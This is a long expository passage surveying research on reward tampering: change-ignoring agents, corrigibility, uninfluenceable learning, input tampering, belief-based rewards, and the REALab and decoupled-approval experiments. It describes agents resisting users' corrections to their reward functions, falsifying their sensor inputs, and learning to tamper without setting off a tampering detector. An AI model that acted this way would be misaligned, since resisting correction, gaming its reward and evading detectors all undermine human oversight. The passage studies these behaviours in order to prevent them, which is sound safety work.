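where the agent scores R₃ with Θ₁. The next reward function has no direct effect on this score, but it determines the next action. An agent that cares about the next action therefore has a reason to control the next reward function, which is Omohundro's argument in graphical form. The change-ignoring agent assumes that A₂ will serve Θ₁ regardless, so in its model of the world Θ₂ is irrelevant to A₂. Once the modeller removes that arrow, no path leads from Θ₂ to the reward, and the reason to control it disappears.

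Everitt and colleagues need two diagrams for the change-ignoring agent, one for reality and one for what the agent assumes. The remedy depends on the agent keeping a false assumption about its own future, which a learning agent might discover is false. Everitt and Hutter suggested that a Q-learning agent may naturally ignore changes to its reward function, while one using the related algorithm SARSA may take them into account.

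### Accepting correction and avoiding damage

An agent is *corrigible* if it cooperates when people correct it. Everitt and Hutter adapted a definition that Nate Soares of MIRI and his colleagues had proposed in 2015. A *weakly* corrigible agent has no incentive to stop the user from updating its objective. A *strongly* corrigible agent also has an incentive to keep such updates possible, for example by repairing a broken communication channel, and it avoids hard-to-reverse changes that the user may later object to.

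The change-considering agent is not even weakly corrigible, because it protects its reward function from changes. This protection is useful against accidents and hackers. The change-ignoring agent is weakly corrigible, but it can change its reward function by accident. If the shortest path to a diamond crosses the parameter tiles, it will walk over them, even though this reverses its goals.

The agent also does not avoid irreversible actions. Everitt and Hutter imagine a user who wants a million diamonds and an agent that can start a diamond-making process that nobody can stop. The agent may know that the user will want to end production after the millionth diamond, but it starts the process anyway because its current reward function counts diamonds. When the user later updates the function, neither of them can stop production.

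In 2016 Everitt and his co-authors were looking for agents that keep their goals, so they considered an agent faulty if it did not anticipate changes to itself. By 2019 the same indifference looked useful, because designers often need to correct a reward function after the agent has started work. To accept these corrections but protect its reward function from other changes, an agent would have to recognise which changes come from its user. Designers can also penalise particular kinds of carelessness. For example, the change-ignoring agent would walk around the parameter tiles if it got a negative reward for standing on them. Everitt and Hutter thought that experiments might be the best way to find out whether anyone can write such penalties for a complex, open-ended environment.

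### Three assumptions

A change-ignoring agent has no reason to tamper only if the diagram contains no other path from the later parameters to its reward. The 2021 paper states this condition as three assumptions, that the reward function is private, uninformative and state-based. Hypothetical variations on the grid show how each assumption can fail.

The reward function is *private* if its parameters affect the rest of the world only through the agent's actions. This condition fails when someone else can read the parameters. For example, a merchant might inspect the agent's program and give three diamonds to any agent that also earns reward for rocks. A change-ignoring agent that likes diamonds and dislikes rocks will flip the rock tile, because three more diamonds are worth 3 per step by its current reward function. It doesn't foresee that it will then fill the goal area with rocks. Everitt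 and Hutter pointed to research on programs that can read each other's source code, where changing one's own reward function can be essential to making a good contract.

The reward function is *uninformative* if the agent learns nothing useful about the world from later parameters that it would not otherwise know. This condition can fail when the user knows more than the agent. Suppose the user discovers that some rocks have diamonds inside and raises Θ_rock. An agent that values only diamonds can infer from the new value that the rocks are worth breaking open. The parameter is now relevant to the agent's next decision, so the agent has a reason to influence when and how the user updates it, even though it gains only from what it learns and not from any particular value.

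The reward function is *state-based* if it scores only Sₜ and not the parameters. A designer trying to make the agent safer might break this rule by subtracting points whenever anyone changes the reward function. Even a change-ignoring agent would then gain by preventing the user from correcting the reward function. A penalty for standing on the parameter tiles does not break the rule, because it depends only on the agent's position.

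The 2016 paper had similarly needed to assume that neither the agent's observations nor its utility depended directly on its self-modifications. Everitt and colleagues noted that a designer could prevent dangerous changes by punishing all self-modification, but some changes are beneficial, such as a rewrite that makes the program faster. A rule that permits only the beneficial changes may be hard to write.

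### Feedback from an expert and a fool

In reward modelling, user feedback trains the reward function. A *naive* reward model computes the current parameters from all the feedback received so far, taken at face value, so the agent can raise its reward by influencing the feedback. In one of Everitt and Hutter's hypothetical cases, a city called AItopia hands its administration to a system that learns from preferences residents submit online. The system discovers that it can submit preferences too, and soon approves all its own actions, including its submissions of approval.

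In the grid, an expert and a fool replace the parameter tiles. The expert reports truthfully what the user wants, while the fool is happy with anything. Everitt and Hutter worked out a simplified version in full. The agent acts twice. Each time, it can ask the expert, ask the fool, try for a rock (which always succeeds) or try for a diamond (which succeeds one time in four). The expert has just reported that the user wants diamonds, and in this version the fool always answers "rock". The agent earns 1 when the object it gathers matches the latest feedback.

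Trying for a diamond twice earns 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 on average. Asking the fool and then gathering a rock earns 1 for certain, so a standard agent asks the fool. A change-ignoring agent scores both plans with the feedback it has when it chooses, under which the rock is worth 0, so it tries for diamonds.

The change-considering agent again resists updates. In a variant where the expert and the fool chase the agent to give it feedback, it runs away from both. Once either one catches it, it flees only from the other. Everitt and Hutter had seen merit in both designs when the reward function was a finished program, but with learned rewards they clearly preferred the change-ignoring agent, because an agent that protects its current reward function would avoid the user's feedback.

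The change-ignoring agent does not seek out the expert. It may wander until it happens to meet one of the two, and it learns the user's wishes only if it finds the expert. Everitt and Hutter therefore added the condition that, in real applications, correct feedback must be much more likely than false feedback to reach the agent.

### Inferring what the user intended

An alternative is *uninfluenceable learning*, in which the reward depends on something that the agent's actions cannot change. In the simplest version, *direct learning*, the agent maximises R(Sₜ; Θ\*), where Θ\* is the intended parameters, fixed from the start. As in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which belongs to this family, the agent never observes Θ\*. It estimates Θ\* by Bayesian inference, starting from a prior and a *likelihood function*, which gives the probability of each piece of feedback for every value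 of Θ\* and every state.

Feedback now serves only as evidence. In the diagram, every path from the feedback to the reward runs through the agent's own later decisions, so the agent gains by making feedback more informative and in no other way. Nor can it plan to push its beliefs towards a convenient answer. Under any policy π, the belief that a Bayesian agent expects to hold later equals the belief it holds now:

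E[P(Θ\* = θ | states and feedback) | π] = P(Θ\* = θ)

Suppose the agent considers it equally likely that the user wants rocks or diamonds. Asking the expert moves the probability of rocks to 1 or 0 with equal chance, so the average stays at one half. Asking the fool leaves the probability at one half, because the fool says "rock" whichever the user wants.

The agent will therefore skip the fool but may have good reason to consult the expert. With the success rates above, gathering rocks without asking earns 0.5 per step on average. An agent that knows the user's wishes earns 1 per step if the user wants rocks and 0.25 if the user wants diamonds, an average of 0.625. With more than five steps left, the agent earns more on average by using one of them to ask. This gives it, unlike the change-ignoring agent, an incentive to keep the user able to answer and to avoid irreversible commitments while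 it expects to learn more.

This requires the designer to specify the likelihood function correctly. The agent cannot learn it from experience, because it never observes Θ\* to compare the feedback with. The designer must state how probable each answer is in every situation, including those where the agent or somebody else has tampered with the feedback. Suppose the function assumes that the expert and the fool are both right 80 percent of the time. If the expert says "diamond" and the fool says "rock", the two answers cancel, and the agent is as uncertain as before, although the expert told the truth. In 2018, Ryan Carey constructed a case where the inference goes badly wrong because the likelihood function is misspecified.

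A wrong likelihood function can also make the agent ignore updates. Suppose the function treats every answer as independent and right 99.9 percent of the time, and the agent has consulted the fool three times. The agent then considers rocks about a billion times more probable than diamonds. When the expert says "diamond", the ratio falls to about a million, and the agent goes on gathering rocks. An instruction from the user would have as little effect, since the agent treats it as one more piece of evidence. Ignoring a mistaken instruction may serve the user well when the agent's confidence is justified, but when it isn't, the user has no way to correct the agent.

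The agent might also gather evidence in harmful ways, such as questioning the user against their will or reading their private messages. Any information about the user's wishes helps it, and the objective doesn't limit how it gets that information. The user's objections would restrain it only as far as its estimate of Θ\* already gives weight to such objections.

To partly remedy a misspecified likelihood function, Everitt and Hutter proposed making the agent change-ignoring about that function alone. The agent would still plan to learn from feedback but would not resist a designer who corrected how it interprets the feedback. Representing this takes extra work because an ordinary influence diagram assumes that everyone in it shares one set of probabilities.

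### Feedback that a safe policy would have received

The other version of uninfluenceable learning uses a *counterfactual reward function*. It rewards the agent according to the feedback that the user would have given if a different, safe policy had been acting. To evaluate a plan, the agent does the following:

1. It predicts the states and the feedback that the plan would produce.
2. From these, together with its past experience, it infers what the user wants and how the environment works.
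3. It works out what feedback the user would have given if the safe policy had acted from the start.
4. It trains a naive reward model on that imagined feedback, and uses the result to score the states that the plan would actually produce.

The designers might obtain the safe policy by training an agent to modest competence in a sealed simulation. If the safe policy in the grid never leaves the left half, where only the expert lives, the imagined feedback always comes from the expert, whatever the agent does. Visiting the fool therefore cannot change the reward function. The agent still benefits from meeting the expert, because it then learns what the expert would have said.

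Armstrong's counterfactual oracle uses the same principle, since its reward depends on a world where nobody reads the answer. Everitt and Hutter also compared the method to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that people write down their values and seal them in an envelope. The system would then try to fulfil whatever values it believed the envelope contained.

This method is less sensitive than direct learning to some errors in the likelihood function. Inferring Θ\* is only an intermediate step towards predicting feedback, so the choice between equivalent parameterisations of Θ\*, for example, does not matter. The reward model can use the imagined feedback as given, because the safe policy never encountered the fool. However, the agent needs a causal model good enough to predict what would have happened under another policy. Everitt and Hutter estimated that this takes about as much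 computation as full Bayesian inference, and cited early attempts to approximate such models with neural networks.

The agent still has an incentive to extract information by force, because it needs to know how the user would have answered. It can also disregard feedback the user actually gives. For example, if the agent fills the goal area with diamonds, the user might say that this is enough. The safe policy would have gathered only a few, so the imagined user would have had no reason to say so. The agent will keep gathering diamonds unless its model and its reward model apply the real user's feedback to the imagined case.

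Because the change-ignoring, direct and counterfactual designs have different weaknesses, Everitt and Hutter suggested running them together and letting each vote on or veto the others' plans. In 2019 they said the next step was to turn the principles into practical algorithms and test them in environments where an agent can tamper.

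## 2019–2021: agents that falsify what their reward function sees

An agent that judges its plans by its current reward function gains nothing by rewriting that function, but it may still gain by feeding the function false information. For example, a self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and then stop driving, even though its reward program works as designed. Everitt and colleagues call this *input tampering*. Their real-life example is virtual reality, which people develop partly to trick their own sense of reward into responding as if they were somewhere more interesting.

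### Pictures on the lens

The model is a *partially observed* Markov decision process, in which neither the agent nor the reward function has direct access to the state. Both receive an observation

Oₜ = O(Sₜ; Φₜ)

where Sₜ contains the features that matter to the task and Φₜ describes how the sensors turn those features into data. The agent's actions can affect Φₜ, which opens a new path to reward in the influence diagram:

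A₁ → Φ₂ → O₂ → R₂

Some changes in Φₜ are harmless. If the agent turns its head, its camera shows something else, as the designers expect. Input tampering occurs when the agent pushes the relationship between features and data outside the range the designers intended. Φₜ covers only the features that matter to the task, because a picture held in front of a camera leaves the camera accurate, but the camera's image no longer indicates where the diamonds are. People have to decide where the intended range ends, because the diagram does not specify it.

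In a new version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the agent sees only four tiles, above and to the right of itself. Its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. Whenever the agent visits a certain tile, a false diamond appears somewhere in its view. Another tile adds a false rock in the same way. The false objects keep their place in the agent's view as it moves. Trying to add a fifth false object removes them all.

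Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps, there is one real diamond, and the goal area fills the agent's view. An agent that brings in the real diamond at step 5 earns 1 at each of 96 steps. Another agent visits the false-diamond tile four times and reaches the goal area at step 13. It earns 4 at each of 88 steps, for a total of 352, without moving a real diamond. A standard reinforcement learner that knows both plans therefore chooses the second.

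### Why the remedy for the reward function does not carry over

Current-reward-function optimisation does not help here, because today's reward function counts four diamonds in a falsified view just as tomorrow's would. The matching remedy would be to score imagined futures with the sensors as they are now, using Φₖ instead of Φₜ. Everitt and Hutter acknowledged in 2019 that this would work in principle, but did not propose it because the observation function is harder to provide than the reward function. Designers can easily let the agent query the reward function, which is usually a program, but the observation function takes a state of the world as its input, so they would have to specify what the camera would show in every possible situation.

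Input tampering is also a special case of gaming, because the agent exploits a weakness in the reward function. The function gives reward for false diamonds because it does not check whether they are real. Most gaming involves no false data; the boat in the lagoon, for instance, hit real targets.

### Sharing one pair of eyes

The model gives the agent and its reward function the same observation, so an agent that deceives its reward function also loses information it needs while it is still looking for diamonds. The diagram shows this need as a second path, O₂ → A₂ → R₃, along which the agent gains only by keeping its observations informative. Giving the reward function a separate camera strengthens the motive to tamper, because the agent can cover that camera and keep its own view clear.

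Ring and Orseau had described both situations in 2011. Their reinforcement learner receives its reward as a number alongside its other observations. It can use the delusion box to replace only that number, without losing any information about the world. They calculated that it will do so by the time it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 1/(2 − r), where r is the average reward it would earn otherwise. For a robot that earns 0.4 per step from cleaning, this threshold is 62.5 percent.

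Their goal-seeking agent has to replace the observations themselves, because its utility depends on them, and this is dangerous if something in the environment can destroy it. They expected such an agent either to pursue its goal honestly or to find safety first, perhaps by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and then use the box. Shared observations may therefore only delay the tampering. In the grid, the delay is short, because an agent that has reached the goal area has nothing more to find out. The tomato-watering agent under its bucket is in a similar position.

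### Rewarding the whole history

Everitt and colleagues discuss two remedies. The first is a *history-based* reward function, which depends on every observation and action so far instead of only the latest observation. They claim that some history-based reward function avoids input tampering whenever a deterministic policy exists that reliably does the task. The argument is short:

1. Take such a policy. Because it is deterministic, it prescribes exactly one action after each possible history.
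2. At every step, let the reward function compare the agent's recorded actions with those the policy prescribes. It pays 1 if they all match and 0 otherwise.
3. An agent that maximises this reward follows the policy and does the task. If it goes to collect false diamonds instead, the history records the deviation and every later reward is 0.

In the grid, this function pays only an agent that goes one step up, moves to the right and then stops.

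Designers who could write this function would already have the policy and could run it directly instead of training an agent. They want a reward function that recognises success, including success by routes they have not thought of, and the claim gives no method for writing one. It shows only that the history contains enough information to tell an honest agent from a cheating one, provided a reliable policy exists. In an unpredictable or unfamiliar environment, there may be no such policy unless the observations carry some information about the task.

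A history-based reward function also cannot stop an agent from replacing it, because once replaced it no longer determines the agent's reward. Designers would have to add a remedy for reward-function tampering, such as scoring whole histories with the current function.

### Rewarding what the agent believes

The second remedy is a *belief-based* reward function, which calculates reward from the agent's own model of the world. Hibbard got the idea from introspection. He cared whether his dogs were happy, and judged that they were, although he could neither see nor hear them. A delusion about the dogs would not serve this motive, because it would make his picture of how they were doing less accurate.

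In his first worked example, the environment has three on–off variables, s, r and v, which normally cycle through seven configurations. At each step, s has a 1 percent chance of taking the wrong value and disrupting the sequence. The agent sees s and v but not r. It earns a reward of 1 whenever one of its action settings matches r, and another setting lets it replace what it sees with values of its choice.

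The hidden variable r always equals the previous value of s, so an agent that keeps observing s can match r every time. If the agent falsifies its observations, it has to extrapolate the sequence from memory. Another unseen disruption may occur at each step, so its guesses get worse until they are no better than chance, which earns 0.5 per step. The agent therefore does not falsify its observations.

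The motive comes entirely from the agent's need for new information. Hibbard noted that in a deterministic world, an agent that has learned an accurate model no longer needs to observe the world and so loses the motive. The designer also has to describe the goal before the agent has learned its model. In the example, the description is "the variable that the agent does not observe", and exactly one variable fits it. The description of a goal such as keeping a particular person healthy may match nothing in the model the agent learns, or it may match several things.

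*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* added the condition that a function scoring the state of the world must depend only on the part of the state that self-delusion hides from the agent. Otherwise the function can give self-delusion a high score, because the delusion is also part of the state. In the grid, "the number of diamonds that appear on the lens" is a fact about the world, and an agent that maximises it will collect pictures of diamonds.

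Everitt and colleagues define the reward as R(Bₜ; Θ), where Bₜ is the agent's *belief state*, a summary of everything in its history that helps it predict future observations. The belief state may be a list of probabilities for the possible hidden states, or the internal values of a neural network. Observations matter only because they keep the beliefs accurate. An agent that remembers adding four pictures to its lens does not believe that it has gathered four diamonds, so it gets no reward for the pictures.

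The remedy works only if the reward function interprets belief states correctly. Otherwise, the agent can game it by reaching belief states that the function misinterprets. The belief state must also contain information about the task. Training a model to predict observations encourages it to track the real diamonds only if they might affect later observations. The grid meets this condition because the view starts out clear and the agent can clear it again. If the pictures were permanent, the model could predict just as well without tracking the real diamonds.

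Designers can partly deal with uncertain evidence by rewarding the agent only when its beliefs clearly indicate that the task is complete, which gives it a reason to obtain good evidence. But errors in the agent's model still make the reward wrong. Hibbard's book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) acknowledges this, and adds that a learned model is always an approximation because the agent has limited experience and computing power.

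### When the model changes

A belief-based reward also depends on how the model encodes its beliefs. Suppose the diamond is in the goal area in state 1 and outside it in state 2. The agent is 90 percent confident of state 1, which its model encodes as (0.9, 0.1). The reward function returns the first number, 0.9. After further training, the model encodes the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9), so the reward function returns 0.1. The agent's preferences have now reversed, and it can raise its reward by pushing the diamond out, even though nothing in the grid has changed.

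Call the model at step t Mₜ. A change-considering agent foresees such reversals and has a reason to prevent them. In the diagram, the reason lies on the path

A₁ → M₂ → A₂ → B₃ → R₃

where the agent computes B₃ with its present model, M₁. It can keep the model as it is, or make sure that any change to the model comes with a matching change to the reward function. The first option protects the agent from accidents, but it also gives the agent a reason to resist further training.

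A change-ignoring agent also computes all its future beliefs with M₁, but it assumes that M₁ will guide its later actions as well. This removes the path through M₂, so the agent has no reason to influence the model. The result requires a fixed reward function and a model that affects the world only through the agent's actions. The agent must also assume that its later selves will not use later models as evidence about the world. Even then, the encoding problem remains, because the designers have to update the reward function if training changes how the model encodes its beliefs.

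Another worry about belief-based rewards is that an agent might alter its own beliefs so that it believes it is getting more reward. In 2019, Everitt and Hutter compared this self-deception to the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which offers people the belief that the world is perfect. They argued that their agents would refuse such an offer because they choose plans using their current beliefs about the future. An agent choosing between gathering diamonds and implanting a belief in diamonds would predict more diamonds from gathering them.

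The researchers had trouble checking for belief tampering with an influence diagram, because the diagram represents the agent's beliefs and would have had to contain itself. They drew the agent's memory instead. The only path from memory to later reward ran through the agent's own decisions, so the agent gained only by keeping its memory informative. This analysis covers many kinds of belief tampering but not all.

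In this argument, the agent is the whole system, planner and world model together. In practice, the planner sometimes finds plans that the world model overrates and that fail in the real environment. Everitt and Hutter agreed that the planner, considered alone, can have an incentive to find such plans. They thought the result would usually be an ineffective agent, which is less dangerous than a capable agent with the wrong goal.

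### One design from several parts

Belief-based rewards and current-reward-function optimisation fit together because they change different parts of the calculation. At step k, the combined agent does the following:

1. It uses its current model Mₖ to predict the belief states that each possible policy would lead to.
2. It scores each predicted belief state with the current reward parameters, as R(Bₜ; Θₖ).
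3. It adds up the scores, picks the policy with the highest total and takes that policy's first action.

It repeats the calculation at the next step with whatever model and reward function it then has. The agent is change-ignoring about both.

| What the agent could alter | Why altering it does not raise the score |
|---|---|
| Reward parameters Θ | The agent scores every future with the present parameters |
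| Observation parameters Φ | The agent scores its beliefs, which allow for tampering it knows about |
| Predictive model M | The agent computes every future belief with the present model |

In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter said their most important result was that the design principles are compatible. The paper's experiments tested only current-reward-function optimisation, in a grid where the agent could change the reward function, so they provide no evidence about belief-based rewards.

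### What the result guarantees

If the diagram is complete and its assumptions hold, tampering is not an instrumental goal for the combined agent, because tampering does not raise any plan's score. Better planning or hacking skills therefore do not increase the agent's incentive to tamper.

The agent can still tamper by accident, for example by walking over a reward-parameter tile on its way to a diamond. It has more reason to avoid the tile that adds false diamonds, because it needs a clear view to find real ones. Everitt and Hutter noted that a trained system's behaviour also depends on its training algorithm, data and random seeds.

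The 2021 paper also lists matters that its analysis sets aside:

- **The choice of reward.** The design does not tell anyone how to write a good reward function. An agent built this way would still circle the lagoon if its reward function counted targets.
- **Side effects.** The agent may do damage that the reward function does not measure.
- **Other objectives.** The analysis covers agents that maximise reward. A system may have internal objectives that differ from its reward, and these can create instrumental goals of their own.
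- **Code that others can read.** The reward function must be private, which it was not in the merchant example, and so must the predictive model.
- **Time and channels.** The model assumes discrete time steps and clearly defined actions and observations. The 2019 version imagines an agent that speeds up the steps where rewards are high and slows them down elsewhere.
- **The learning setting.** The agent learns one fixed task while it acts.

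In later work on sensor tampering, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, tested a different approach in gridworlds. Their method, MONA, trains agents to optimise over a short horizon and relies on far-sighted approval to account for longer-term effects. In their experiments, it prevented multi-step reward hacking, even when the trainers could not detect the hacking.

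## 2020–2021: experiments with learning agents

An agent that judges the future by its present reward function has to predict future states and evaluate them with that function. Most reinforcement learners of the time did neither and learned only from the rewards they received. In November 2020, DeepMind researchers published two papers on whether such agents tamper with their feedback and whether a small change to the learning rule would stop them. *REALab*, by Ramana Kumar, Jonathan Uesato, Richard Ngo, Everitt, Krakovna and Legg, describes a simulated world in which an agent can interfere with its own feedback. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, by Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, tests the change in that world. A third study, from February 2021, examined how learning algorithms respond when something overrides their actions.

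### Feedback made of blocks

In a standard simulator, a program calculates the reward and passes it directly to the learning algorithm. The agent can move objects in the simulated world, but none of them affects the reward on its way to the learner. No experiment in the simulator can distinguish an agent that would tamper with its reward if it could from one that would not, because both behave in exactly the same way. When Kumar, Uesato and colleagues asked for comments on drafts of the two papers, they hoped to clarify why the objection that the agent only maximised the reward function it was given is usually the wrong framing. Outside a simulator, the agent learns from a signal delivered by a physical process, and that signal can stop matching the function.

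REALab stores feedback in *registers*, objects in a simulated 3D room. In these experiments, each register consists of two blocks, a base and an offset, and the distance between them represents a number. At each step, the designers' program computes the feedback and writes it into the register, and the learning algorithm reads it back. If the agent pushes or throws one of the blocks, the algorithm reads a false value. Moving the offset block corrupts only the next reading, while moving the base block corrupts every later one. In each task, the agent sees the room from a first-person view and collects apples within a time limit.

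The mathematical model behind REALab is the *corrupt feedback MDP*, or CFMDP. It extends the 2017 model by allowing feedback other than reward, and by letting the agent ask about something other than what it is doing. Each step runs as follows:

1. In state Sₜ, the agent takes an action and submits a *query* Kₜ.
2. The user answers with the true feedback Dₜ₊₁ = δ(Sₜ, Kₜ), where δ is the feedback function.
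3. The action moves the world to state Sₜ₊₁.
4. The agent receives the observed feedback c(Sₜ₊₁, Kₜ, Dₜ₊₁), where c is the corruption function.

The state includes the positions of the blocks, so the agent can tamper in step 3 and read the result in step 4. If every query is the action just taken and δ is the true reward function, the model describes an ordinary reinforcement learner whose reward may be false.

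The researchers hoped REALab could serve as a unit test for tampering incentives, like the small checks programmers run on single pieces of code. An agent that fails by throwing blocks around to raise its score shows that its training rewards tampering. A pass proves less, because an agent in REALab can tamper only by moving objects, whereas a personal assistant might try to change its user's opinions, which the blocks don't represent. The designers also write the program that supplies the true feedback, and one reader of the drafts was nervous about relying on a handwritten model of reliable feedback.

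### Approval in place of reward

Uesato and colleagues describe an assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are. Over time, it may learn to make the user easier to satisfy, for example by encouraging a habit of giving high ratings. The researchers wanted a learning rule that would not encourage this, even though the assistant can influence every channel for telling it what to do.

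The method replaces reward with *approval*. The feedback δ(s, a) is higher for actions that the supervisor prefers in state s, and it already takes long-term consequences into account. For example, a supervisor can approve of a step towards a distant apple immediately, whereas a reward would arrive only when the agent reached the apple. The agent can therefore be *myopic*, choosing the action with the highest expected approval and ignoring everything later. The theory assumes that the supervisor knows the environment well enough to judge where each action leads.

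A myopic agent has no incentive to prepare for tampering. Only the approval for the current step counts, so it gains nothing by crossing the room towards a register. But when a register is already within reach, pushing one of its blocks can raise the agent's approval immediately. An ordinary approval agent gets feedback only on the action it has just taken, so the feedback on a push is always read from the block that the agent has just moved.

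One solution would be for the agent to propose each action to a supervisor, who scores it before the agent carries it out. The score would then arrive before any tampering, but the agent would have to wait for an answer at every step. *Decoupled approval* has a similar effect without the wait. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It performs one, asks for approval of the other, and learns only from that answer. The 2017 agent with decoupled feedback learned about a random state, whereas this agent asks about the state it is in, so its questions stay relevant to the situations it meets.

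### Why the corruption cancels out

If tampering could change feedback in any way at all, the No Free Lunch theorem would apply and nothing could be learned from it. Uesato and colleagues therefore assumed that each state adds a fixed amount to the feedback, whatever the agent has asked about:

observed feedback = δ(s, k) + c_s′

Here k is the query and s′ is the state after the agent acts. This assumption holds for an agent that presses a button adding 10 to every score.

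In one example, an agent chooses between two actions. The supervisor gives feedback of 1 for the desired action and 0 for the corrupting one, but taking the corrupting action adds 10 to whatever feedback the agent receives next.

| | Asks about the desired action | Asks about the corrupting action |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the desired action | 1 | 0 |
| Takes the corrupting action | 11 | 10 |

An ordinary approval agent always asks for feedback on the action it takes, so it sees only the 1 and the 10 and learns to corrupt its feedback. A decoupled agent can end up in any of the four cells. In each row, the desired action scores 1 more than the corrupting one, so the agent correctly ranks the desired action higher whichever action it takes.

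The first algorithm, DA-PG, applies this to *policy gradients*, a family of methods that adjust the parameters θ of a policy directly. After each step, it changes them by

α · (observed feedback) · ∇log π(k | s)

where α is a step size and the last factor is the direction that makes the queried action more probable. The proof that corruption does no systematic harm takes three steps:

1. Write the observed feedback as δ(s, k) + c_s′. The average update then has two parts, one from the approval and one from the corruption.
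2. The corruption depends on the action taken and the direction of the update depends on the query. The agent drew these independently, so the average of their product is the product of their averages, E[c_s′] · E[∇log π(k | s)].
3. The second average is zero. The probabilities of all actions add up to 1, so making one more probable makes others less so, and these changes cancel when the policy itself supplies the weights.

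Only the approval part is left, so the average update is the same as if nobody had tampered. Suppose the agent in the example chooses each action half the time, and a single parameter sets the odds. The average change to that parameter, before multiplying by α, is +0.25, towards the desired action, with or without the corruption. For the ordinary approval agent, it is −2.25, towards tampering.

This holds on average, not for each update. In the example, the corruption moves the feedback by 10 when the true difference is only 1, so the learner has to learn from very noisy feedback.

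Uesato and colleagues also defined an incentive as the behaviour that a learning algorithm tends to produce, either in the direction of its average update or in the policy it finally settles on. In the earlier papers, an incentive depended on what an agent would gain. Uesato and colleagues proved that DA-PG's average update never lowers expected approval for simple policies that mix two fixed ones. They had no proof that neural network policies converge to the best one.

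### A leak through the training history

The second algorithm, DA-QL, applies decoupling to Q-learning, where sampling two actions independently was not enough. In the two-action example, a Q-learner might choose the action with the highest estimate 95 percent of the time, both when selecting an action to take and when selecting one to request feedback on.

While the corrupting action is the favourite, the corruption averages 9.5, so queries about the desired action return 10.5 on average and queries about the corrupting action return 9.5. The estimate for the desired action rises slowly, because the agent rarely queries it, until it overtakes the other estimate and the desired action becomes the favourite. The corruption then drops to an average of 0.5. Nearly all the queries are now about the desired action and return about 1.5, so the estimate for that action falls fast. The estimate for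 the corrupting action stays near 9.5 because the agent hardly ever queries it, and the corrupting action soon becomes the favourite again.

The two draws are independent at any one moment, but the policy that makes both changes during training, so queries about the corrupting action cluster in the periods when the agent is taking it. Uesato and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the size of each update by the probability of the query, which makes rare queries count for more. Each step then gives both estimates the same average weight, so the corruption raises both equally. They proved that, with a finite number of states and actions, the difference between any two estimates converges to the true difference in approval.

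Each algorithm ran 100 times on the example, starting from random estimates. DA-QL preferred the desired action more than 80 percent of the time in 98 runs, DA-PG in 95, DA-QL without the correction in 15, and ordinary approval Q-learning in none.

The uncorrected version shows that inferring an agent's incentives from its objective can be misleading. Both versions of DA-QL learn from the same feedback function, so an influence diagram with that function as its utility would predict the same behaviour for both. Uesato and colleagues saw the two kinds of analysis as complementary, with diagrams used to find designs and close study of the algorithm used to check the assumptions.

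### Apples behind a locked door

In the main experiment, *Unlock Door*, a large room contains small apples worth 1 each. A large apple worth 10 lies in another room, whose door opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small apples first.

The agents used two established deep learning methods, R2D2 for Q-learning and PPO for policy gradients. Most of them trained for eight hours, or about 100 million steps. Uesato and colleagues compared the decoupled agents with several others:

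- a standard agent, which learned from rewards stored in registers;
- ordinary approval agents, which were myopic but asked about the action they took;
- a standard agent with a *tampering detector*, a network trained to recognise tampering, which reduced the reward as its suspicion rose and ended the episode when it judged tampering more likely than not;
- an agent with secure feedback, which received the true reward directly.

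An episode counted as tampered with if the observed feedback differed from the true feedback by more than 10 at any point. The return was the true reward over an episode.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard with tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| DA-QL without the correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| DA-QL | 12% | 11.9 |
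| Approval policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| DA-PG | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure feedback | 6% | 14.8 |

The standard agent learned to play with the blocks and collected almost no apples. The agent with secure feedback could gain nothing from the blocks, so its 6 percent tampering rate measures how often an agent knocks into them by accident. DA-PG tampered no more often than that.

Myopia accounts for most of the improvement. The approval agents tampered when a register lay on their way to the apples, typically by picking it up or throwing it, and then went back to the task, but they did not seek registers out. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering, cutting the rate from 18 to 6 percent for policy gradients and from 26 to 12 percent for Q-learning. The return for policy gradients rose from 13.4 to 13.7, but this gain is too small to be meaningful, since returns could differ by nearly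 1 between training runs.

The tampering rates are steadier, varying by less than 3 percentage points between runs for every agent except the standard ones, which varied by 20 points. But each figure averages only two runs, too few to judge the spread reliably.

Uesato and colleagues first tried the detector on a standard agent that had not been used to develop it, and it detected every episode with tampering. Adding it to the agent with secure feedback reduced accidental tampering from 6 to 2 percent. But when they trained a standard agent against the detector, the agent learned to spin between the two blocks and shift each a little at a time, and it tampered without setting off the detector in 46 percent of episodes. A detector that works on agents trained without it can fail once an agent's reward depends on evading it. Uesato and colleagues suggested combining detectors with a learning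 rule that does not reward undetected tampering, or using them only to decide whether a finished system is fit for release.

They also trained agents to imitate a demonstrator. With secure demonstrations, these agents tampered in 8 percent of episodes and had a return of 14.0. When the demonstrations came through registers, one kind of agent lost about half its return and another lost about three-quarters. The register stored the demonstrator's action as a number, and a bump to the base block could shift that number for the rest of the episode, turning one action into another. The same constant error is harmless when agents learn from approval, because it doesn't change the differences in approval between actions.

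### Approval without people

On a second task, *Seek-Avoid*, where the agent collects good objects and avoids bad ones, decoupling made no visible difference to tampering. The standard agent tampered in 68 percent of episodes, and every approval agent, decoupled or not, in 1 to 3 percent. Uesato and colleagues attributed this to the source of the approval, which they had trained to penalise tampering in this task but not in Unlock Door. Without that penalty, the approval source tampered often on Seek-Avoid, and so did the agents that learned from it. Decoupling stops an agent from being rewarded for the corruption it causes, but it does not help if the supervisor approves of tampering.

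A third test supports the theory more clearly, though in a much simpler setting. Uesato and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments, each with ten states and four actions, and made the corruption larger than the rewards. DA-PG earned more than 80 percent of the approval source's true return in every environment, while ordinary approval policy gradients did so in 35 percent of them.

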